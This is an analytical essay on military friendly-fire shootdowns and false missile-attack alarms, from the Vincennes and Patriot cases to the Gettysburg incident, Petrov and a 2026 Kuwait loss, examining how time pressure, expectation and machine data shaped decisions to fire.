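Much less is certain about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in early March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down and that all six crew members had ejected, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Kuwait accepted responsibility. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed only that hostile fire was not the cause, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*.

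The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the three US F-15s, citing three people familiar with the investigation's initial findings. Reuters could not independently verify the account at the time, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. Early reports had blamed missiles fired from the ground. A Central Command spokesman declined to discuss whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved while the investigation continued.

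By early October 2026, neither government appeared to have published an inquiry report. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counts the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That supports the official explanation but does not show whether the newspaper is right about who fired or why.

The circumstances would have made Kuwaiti forces more likely to see any unknown aircraft as hostile. Iranian drones were crossing into Kuwait, and one had recently killed six American soldiers at a port there. A source told the *Journal* that Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar picked up the American jets coming towards them. Expectation may have led to this mistake too, but a nervous force can also really be short of time, particularly when some of the objects on its radar are missiles.

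A former US Air Force fighter pilot called the incident "perplexing" in remarks to *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that NDTV relayed. He said a pilot on an air-defence mission first queries the other aircraft electronically. Even if the F-15Es had their transponders off, he said, an attack would not have been justified unless they showed hostile intent, and "if they're just flying, that's not hostile intent". It isn't publicly known whether the transponders were on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot sent a query, or whether a controller directed him to fire, so people outside the inquiry can't yet tell whether he had seconds or minutes, or which fact he failed to use.

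### What fighter pilots say about workload and delegation

Pilots describe the overload that the Uruzgan crew experienced as a normal hazard of their work. Major James Hurley, an F-15 instructor with more than 1,300 flying hours, wrote *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (2026) for officers who plan air operations. He argues that even the most capable pilot can become overloaded in the busiest parts of a mission. A pilot has to interpret several displays, follow several radio channels and coordinate a large formation, often while flying the aircraft. The strain grows when several things change at once.

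The usual remedy is to delegate. Hurley writes that when a flight lead sends a wingman to engage a group of enemy aircraft, the lead trusts him to do it in the expected way and stops actively supervising that task. This frees the lead's attention for everything else. Pilots earn such trust over years of shared briefings, debriefings and agreed ways of flying together, and they can lose it quickly after a breach.

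The shootdown of the Black Hawks shows how delegation can fail. Each F-15 pilot could assume that the other had properly identified the helicopters, and both could assume that the AWACS crew would speak up if it knew of friendly helicopters. Delegation reduces workload because people stop checking one another, which is usually sensible but becomes dangerous when they haven't agreed who is responsible for a critical check.

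Hurley expects AI to relieve pilots of some work but also create more. He would give machines repetitive, data-heavy tasks, such as managing the sensors of a whole formation. But he argues that the burden on the pilot grows as AI contributes more to making sense of a fight and prosecuting targets, because the pilot must interpret the machine's output and remains responsible for what the machine does. Current methods of controlling uncrewed wingmen use a separate tablet, which draws the pilot's eyes away from the aircraft's main displays. Hurley wants those controls built into the cockpit displays and the machines to report a confidence level, along with when and from where they observed the target.

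He would also leave the most consequential steps to people. In one example, an uncrewed aircraft contributes sensor data to help identify a contact, but only a human may declare the contact hostile or clear a weapon for release. If the aircraft loses track of its target during an attack, the operator may need to confirm that it has found the same target again. He wants pilots to practise this in real flight, and he objects to plans, described in a 2024 report to Congress, to conduct uncrewed-wingman training virtually. He argues that simulators can't fully reproduce the variability and unexpected behaviour that pilots will meet in the air.

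The older cases suggest a limit to this division of labour. In 1994 humans made the hostile declaration and fired, after two visual passes, and both pilots attacked the wrong aircraft. Reserving the declaration for people protects against a machine's misidentification only if they have some way to notice it. Hurley's proposal that machines report their uncertainty would partly help, but not when the machine assigned high confidence to a wrong identification. Hurley doesn't measure workload. He argues from experience and other people's research, so his paper is better evidence of how a serving pilot understands the problem than of how often overload leads to a wrong shot.

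Pilots don't agree on how far workload and confusion excuse a mistake. Brigadier General John Dallager, an F-15 pilot who commanded Wickson and May's wing, called May's errors "reasonable". Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, an F-16 pilot who commanded the whole operation, testified that he would probably never understand Wickson's mindset. Both men knew how busy a fighter cockpit can be, but neither was a neutral judge, because Dallager was speaking of his own pilots and Pilkington's command was partly to blame.

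### Was time really short?

One way to sort these cases is by what would most likely have prevented the shot. Lack of time was the main cause only if another minute would have helped and the shooter could not safely have waited that long.

| Case | Time before firing | Fact that went unused | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | About 8 minutes from first radar contact | Friendly IFF returns on the AWACS screens | Expectation, with missing information |
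| Tarnak Farm, 2002 | A few minutes | The order to hold fire | Expectation, with missing information |
| British convoy, 2003 | About 5 minutes | Orange recognition panels | Expectation, with missing information |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | More than 3 hours | Reports of children; the vehicles' course | Too much information, with expectation |
| Khowst, 2009 | Unclear | The other Rangers' positions, if anyone knew them | Missing information, perhaps with too little time |
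| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet possible to say |

The labels are judgements, and some cases could be classified differently. Someone who puts more weight on the failure to tell Schmidt about the exercise would list missing information first for Tarnak Farm. A single line in his briefing might well have prevented the attack and would have taken almost no effort to add. But he had been told to hold fire, and he could have followed that order without knowing what the Canadians were doing. The A-10 pilots also needed a better answer from their controller, but the panels were a reason to doubt the one they got.

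Hindsight makes all the unused facts look more obvious than they were. An AWACS crew sees many stray radar returns that mean nothing, and a drone crew hears many tentative reports that turn out to be wrong. These cases are also well known because they ended badly. Inquiries seldom examine the times when a pilot made the same quick assumption and was right, so we can't tell from the record how often such assumptions fail.

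Even so, the crews in the four attacks that inquiries examined had more than a few seconds to decide. Schmidt had the least time, dropping his bomb about half a minute after he claimed self-defence, and he created that urgency himself. Once a pilot believes he has found an enemy, waiting feels like giving that enemy a chance to shoot or escape, whether or not it can do either. More time would have helped these crews only if they had used it to question their first identification. Aircrews can often gain that time by flying away, but a ship's crew usually can't when a missile is coming towards it.

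## What went wrong aboard warships and at missile batteries?

Crews of ships and missile batteries see an approaching aircraft mainly as a symbol and a few numbers on a screen, so they depend on the data being right and on reading it correctly. In 1988 the crew of a US cruiser misread accurate data and shot down an airliner with 290 people on board. In 2003 US missile crews killed three aviators on their own side after trusting false data.

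### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and climbed towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner by radar and recorded its movements on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's memories for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). In this chronology, heights and distances come from the tapes, and times are in Iranian local time.

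| Time | Airliner's height and distance | Aboard the *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Just airborne, 87 km | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 2,500 ft, 81 km | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 4,000 ft, 74 km | The crew send a first radio warning, on a military frequency |
| 10:20 | 6,200 ft, 63 km | The supervisor reports a military IFF code, and the crew relabel the track as an F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
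| 10:21 | 7,000 ft, 54 km | The captain says he will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 10,000 ft, 37 km | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 11,200 ft, 30 km | Reports that the aircraft is descending begin late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 12,950 ft, 19 km | The captain fires two missiles, which hit at 13,500 ft |

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend. In the previous month, US ships in the area had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, even though well over a thousand airliners crossed the region every week. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says the flight schedule didn't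 correct the crew's expectation partly because the control room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight left late.

The F-14 label came from a genuine IFF reply, probably sent by another aircraft. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF equipment accepted replies only from a fixed distance, so he was still listening to the airfield after the airliner had left it. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code he saw. The main Aegis system linked only the civilian code to the airliner.

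The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to senior officers over a voice circuit, gave correct heights and distances until the airliner was about 28 kilometres away. He then began to report that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own readout would have shown it climbing throughout. Three other crew members agreed with him, though perhaps not independently. Captain William Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

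Investigators never established why the petty officer made this mistake. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out distances that listeners took for altitudes. This is plausible because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away. As the distance fell to 11, 10 and 9 miles, listeners on a noisy circuit could easily have taken numbers given without units for thousands of feet.

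Some later analysts blame a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474 and then 4131, and the old number went to an aircraft about 200 kilometres away. At 10:22 an operator looked up 4474 for five seconds, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner was actually flying at about 385. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships, but somebody could still have looked up the wrong number by hand.

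### Did the false descent cause the shot?

The US Department of Defense published its inquiry with comments by two senior officers who disagreed about how much the last report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. He censured the air-warfare officer who had passed it to Rogers without checking the readout on his own console. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report had been decisive, since Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and not answering warnings. The defense secretary sided with Crowe and ordered the censure withdrawn.

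Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away, although he already had most of the evidence against it other than its reported descent. That favours Crist's view, because the descent was the main new information he received afterwards. But the aircraft was also getting too close for him to wait much longer, so the effect of the reported descent can't be separated from that of the shrinking distance. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, an opinion that advocates of automation can cite.

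Rogers first learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Someone could have read the aircraft's height from a console in a few seconds, so the crew had time for the most useful check. But Rogers was mostly focused on the gunboats, and after the gun jammed the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The large screen in front of him could show the aircraft's course and speed but not its height, so he needed to look at a smaller readout or rely on somebody else for that.

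The airliner's failure to reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners don't normally receive. Those on the civilian distress frequency didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to that frequency.

The crew's mistaken beliefs about the aircraft also persisted after the shooting. The ship reported that evening that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty found that this was the height of the wreckage 33 seconds after the first missile struck. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe had told the public the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. It was climbing inside the corridor, about six kilometres from the centreline.

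Leaks from the inquiry led to headlines such as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, argues that this kind of verdict overlooks earlier decisions by designers. The US military has usually had contractors specify and build software before its users can try it properly. By then, a confusing display is expensive to change. The missing height and the IFF setting that didn't follow its target fit this argument well. But design can't explain everything, because the petty officer had the correct height on his own screen.

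### The captain who saw no threat

The US frigate *Sides*, about 33 kilometres to the northeast, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was no threat. He considered how far it would pass from his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft and how earlier flights had behaved. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

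Carlson didn't know that the aircraft was an airliner, but he judged it correctly because he had asked what it could do and whether it was behaving like an attacker. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he learned only minutes after the shootdown that his own specialists had recognised its civilian transponder. Two of them remembered telling a senior officer on the *Sides* that it was a civilian flight, but the officer didn't remember hearing them.

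Carlson also had an easier decision than Rogers. The aircraft was heading for the *Vincennes*, not the *Sides*, and nobody was shooting at his ship. An F-14 that posed no danger to the *Sides* could still have threatened the *Vincennes*. The comparison shows that the available data could support a calm reading, but it doesn't show that Carlson would have read them the same way in Rogers's position.

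Carlson could have objected on the radio. The *Vincennes* had announced at 10:21 that it intended to fire, and reporting that the aircraft was climbing would have taken a few seconds. But a superior had just placed the *Sides* under Rogers's tactical control, and Carlson assumed that the crew of the better-equipped cruiser might know something he didn't. His ship sent the aircraft one more warning instead.

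The following year Carlson publicly criticised the *Vincennes*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports that other sailors had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser" and that Carlson thought restraint was not its "long suit". He had his own conduct to defend, but other evidence supports part of his complaint. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters, where it had gone to fight the gunboats. The aircraft left Rogers limited time to decide, but the battle that kept him from examining it was partly his own choice.

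### Patriot crews and a machine that was wrong

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against both aircraft and ballistic missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each engagement, while in its automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, thought those rules were too "brittle" for lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks are common.

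When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent. He warned officials in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but they took little notice.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, queried the aircraft by IFF and got no reply. A British board of inquiry thought the aircraft's IFF had probably failed and found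 that the battery was missing some of the codes it needed.

The crew had trained mainly to recognise general types of threat rather than false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which cut them off from much of the wider air picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been right, since the missile would have been heading for their own radar.

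After this shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look". Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but a battery was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

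The new procedure had put a person back in the loop, but he gave his order without knowing, or without remembering under pressure, that it amounted to permission to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight and thought both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley's explanation of the launch is more convincing than the board's, since a person can't judge a shot he doesn't know he is ordering. He explains less fully what happened in the seconds after launch, when somebody might still have aborted the missile.

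### Why a rare error caused a large share of mistakes

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. Batteries had faced nine threatening ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,500 sorties per missile. Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns among Patriot's 11 engagements. The batteries therefore shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but about 18% of their engagements were mistakes.

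An operator deciding whether to trust the system needs to know how often it is wrong when it tells him to shoot. That share can be high even when the overall error rate is as reassuring as one in 20,000 flights, because the system encounters far more friendly aircraft than enemy targets.

The Board found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also criticised how poorly IFF performed and how little information air-defence units exchanged. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support this. Hawley similarly thought the Army had treated supervising a nearly autonomous system as much the same job as operating an older one, although watching for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute requires different skills.

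The displays didn't make that job easier. *Machine Failing* quotes Hawley as saying that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already paid for it.

Distrusting Patriot would also have been dangerous, because a missile that gets through can kill as many people as firing at the wrong target. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error in Patriot's software grew as the computer ran continuously, until the system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. Technical staff knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they hadn't expected crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

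### A misaligned radar near Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had left its airspace open to airliners.

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said three days later that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. He claimed that the operator couldn't reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Iran's aviation investigators later reported that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the radar with north. The radar's bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction.

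In this account, people caused the machine's error and then trusted the result. But a misaligned radar gets an aircraft's direction wrong, not its height or whether it is climbing. The operator therefore still had some evidence that the aircraft wasn't a cruise missile, which would normally fly low. Other airliners had taken off from Tehran that morning, so the crew could also have found the fault before the emergency by checking whether one of them appeared in the right place on the screen.

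Iran had an interest in presenting the shooting as a split-second error, and outsiders haven't been able to verify that the operator had ten seconds. A Canadian government forensic team reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence of premeditation, but it held Iran's authorities responsible and criticised their explanation as incomplete. Even if the operator did have ten seconds, senior officials had already had hours to close the airspace, which would have kept the airliner off his screen.

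### Friendly jets over the Red Sea

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two American F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser was defending the carrier and its accompanying ships from the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking them with missiles and drones. The two crew members of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

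The cruiser's equipment had been failing for weeks. Its IFF (identification friend or foe) system worked only intermittently, and the ship kept losing its connection to Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment problems. The sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF had failed.

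That ignorance made the jets' silence seem like much stronger evidence than it was. Suppose a working IFF gets replies from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the IFF is out of order half the time, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile. An operator who thinks the equipment is working will treat this weak clue as nearly conclusive.

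People who knew the flight plan might have corrected the mistake, but the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it three days earlier. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis then responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Air Force Times reports. People aboard believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they labelled the two jets "unknown".

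The investigators also found a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up insistently when they think something is wrong. There was confusion about what the ship was shooting at, and the crew either ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. A lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile track at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the minute the shooting began. Someone then said over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired at the other jet about a minute after the first shot.

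Investigators blamed the captain even though his equipment had failed. According to TWZ, they called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, but added that action at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and an inexperienced strike group. Sharing the blame is fairer than holding the captain solely responsible, because he had to decide under attack, while his superiors had weeks to repair the IFF, tell the crew not to rely on it or give the ships more time to train together.

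### Two opposite failures

Telling crews to trust their systems would have helped prevent the *Vincennes* shootdown in 1988, but it would have made the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 more likely, because those crews needed to doubt what their systems showed. Telling crews to be sceptical has the reverse problem, because a sceptical sailor can reject a correct reading that contradicts the attack he expects.

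The people involved were more alike than this contrast suggests. Rogers's air-warfare officer accepted his shipmates' reports much as the Patriot crews accepted the computer's classification. He told investigators that he had worked with these people, knew them to be reliable and had no reason to doubt them. Their reports were wrong this time, and he couldn't tell that from their general reliability.

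A better instruction is to identify the fact on which the shot depends and check it against an independent source. On the *Vincennes*, that fact was the aircraft's height, which the crew could have checked on a nearby readout. On the *Gettysburg*, it was whether any friendly jets were still airborne, which the carrier could have told them. The Tornado's case is harder because the battery's crew had poor communications and believed that a missile was coming at them. They could have questioned the symbol, but they had little to check it against. The people who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment therefore had more power to prevent the mistake than the crew did.

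| Case | What the machine showed | What people believed | Time available | Who could have objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, though a separate IFF display showed a stray military one | A descending F-14 | About 3 min 40 s for the captain | The air-warfare officer; the captain of the *Sides* |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | About a minute | The battery crew; higher headquarters, with better communications |
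| F/A-18 over Iraq, 2003 | A ballistic missile that didn't exist | A missile was coming, but the order would only ready the launchers | Unclear, but short | The battery crews, who could know they were in automatic mode |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong direction, by Iran's account | An incoming cruise missile | Ten seconds, by Iran's unverified claim | The command centre, if the operator had reached it |
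| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unknown tracks, with IFF and Link 16 unreliable | Cruise missiles, and all friendly jets safely landed | Not public for the first shot; about a minute more before the next | The cruiser's watch team; the carrier group's battle watch captain |

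## When have people under pressure judged correctly?

Crews also get these decisions right, but a correct decision to hold fire seldom leaves a public record. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, investigators reconstructed the encounter almost second by second. They also counted the many other aircraft that US ships had challenged in the previous month, which is mainly why the public knows about them.

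### Why accidents can't give an error rate

Working out how often crews mistakenly fire at harmless aircraft requires knowing how often harmless aircraft looked threatening, which can't be learned from accident reports alone. Suppose investigators know of five mistaken shots. If harmless aircraft had alarmed crews ten times, the crews were wrong half the time. If it had happened 1,000 times, they were wrong once in 200.

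Accident records do include some cases where a crew failed to fire at a real threat, because a missile that gets through leaves damage. In 1987 the crew of the US frigate *Stark* didn't fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors. The records mostly leave out harmless aircraft that a crew briefly worried about and then let pass.

The American missile-warning system is an exception, because its operators kept count. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records that from January 1979 to June 1980 duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about odd sensor readings and another 147 about detections that might threaten North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people. None led to a missile attack conference, which would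 include the president.

Someone who knew only the two or three famous alarms would greatly overestimate how often the staff came close to disaster. But these figures don't measure how well the staff could tell an attack from a false alarm. There was no attack, so an officer who called every alarm false without looking at the evidence would have been right every time.

Stories of good judgement are also a biased sample, because people retell hunches that proved right, while wrong ones are more likely to appear in accident reports.

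### The missile that looked like a jet

Early on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* was off Kuwait with American warships, including the battleship *Missouri*. According to the official British despatch in The Gazette, the ship's radar detected a fast-moving contact leaving the coast 21 miles away. In less than a minute the operations team judged it to be a Silkworm anti-ship missile, and they destroyed it with two missiles. A Royal Navy commander told reporters that the crew fired within 50 seconds of detection, according to an Associated Press report quoted by the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. At 270 metres per second, the Silkworm would have taken a little over two minutes to cover 21 miles.

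American jets returned to their carrier over the same coast as the missile, and its blip looked just like theirs on radar. Michael Riley, the officer watching the screen, later said he had recognised the missile because it was faster. Connors recounts in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions* that experts who replayed the radar tapes concluded he couldn't have worked out its speed in the time he had.

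Further analysis suggested another cue. Near the coast, echoes from the land cluttered the screen. The missile was flying lower than the jets did, so it emerged from the clutter later and farther out to sea. Riley had watched many jets emerge, and a blip that first appeared farther out would have seemed faster. Klein treats this as expert recognition, the process behind his recognition-primed decision model. Recognition would also explain why Riley gave the wrong reason. Klein (2011) argues in *Insight* that people can't trace where their intuitive judgements come from, because those judgements rest on knowledge they can't put into words.

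The explanation is plausible, but the analysts knew the blip was a missile when they looked for a cue, and anyone who searches a recording for small differences will probably find some. A better test would show experienced officers recordings of many jets and a few missiles without telling them which were which.

Riley may also have based his decision to fire on the contact's height. Klein's 1998 book *Sources of Power* says a second radar measured it at about 1,000 feet, lower than the jets usually flew, before Riley gave the order. He had made up his mind by then, but a much higher reading could still have stopped him. Some retellings say he never received the height, so it isn't clear how much he relied on intuition.

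### False missiles on American screens

The staff who handled false warnings in 1979 and 1980 had much clearer evidence to check. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected data from satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine, and from radars, which track the missile. It sent its analysis to command posts at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars. A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, but one from a submarine could have taken much less.

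On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live displays. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected nothing. Brown wrote that they had judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD's assessment took eight minutes.

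The staff's expectations also helped. Relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so the staff were somewhat sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. They still took precautions. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board.

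The next major false alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. NORAD told SAC it had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes, SAC nevertheless ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A Pentagon screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's messages.

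Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't change as they would in an attack, and they differed between command posts. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter, explains why the first clue was so easy to notice. The same boards showed both the computer's warning and the sensor readings. By contrast, the captain's large screen on the *Vincennes* didn't show the aircraft's height.

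Pavel Podvig, a nuclear arms analyst, argues on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), that in this alert officers followed checklists over their own judgement, and that having a human in the loop guaranteed nothing. NORAD judged the data false by 2:40, but nine minutes later a Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference. This led to further precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted about 33 minutes. The senators accepted the explanation that the officer had called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this much too generous.

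Podvig is right about the conference. He is less critical of SAC for starting its bombers' engines on 3 June, because he accepts that this step was arguably reversible. It could have saved the bombers if the warning had been real, and it didn't require anyone to believe the display. He finds SAC's actions on 6 June harder to justify. The same fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC started the engines again. SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert, 13 of them after the duty officers' conference had closed. Afterwards, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before acting, under most conditions. The officers could already make that comparison, but their instructions hadn't required it.

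Two other alarms were harder to dismiss because the sensors had detected something real. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, was on both calls. He wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that on 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told his superior that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

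The second conference was called over actual Soviet missiles. On 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area one of them might hit included Alaska and part of Oregon. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that the conference ended after about five minutes, once the staff knew where the missiles would land. If the faulty chip had produced its false numbers during that launch, the staff would have lost their best reason to disbelieve those numbers.

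### Petrov's five minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a control centre near Moscow when satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. About 120 people in the control room turned to look at him, according to the Sun Journal. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction, according to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017). A six-month investigation found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches, according to TIME.

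His most specific reason was the number of missiles. His training had led him to expect a massive attack, and five missiles made little sense as the start of a nuclear war. He also knew the satellite warning system because he had worked on it. By later accounts, specialists watching the satellites' images saw no missiles, but the light was poor enough that they could have missed them. Ground radars could have given a more independent check, but only after the missiles rose above the horizon, which would have been too late for his first report.

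Petrov described his thinking differently over the years. He told one interviewer about a "funny feeling in my gut" (Peace Magazine, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). In WGBH's account, he resolved not to cause a third world war and thought the Americans probably didn't want one either. But in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, he said he hadn't had time to think about whether he would start a war (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015). Like Riley, he may not have known exactly what persuaded him.

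Even if the odds of a real attack were 50/50, calling the alarm false was probably the better choice for Petrov. If the missiles were real, radars would have detected them some minutes later, and his superiors would have lost part of their warning time. If he had confirmed a false attack, they might have launched a real one. But Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors could also have waited for the radars.

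### How well did these cases meet the four conditions?

| Case | Time to judge | Independent information | Understanding of likely errors | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
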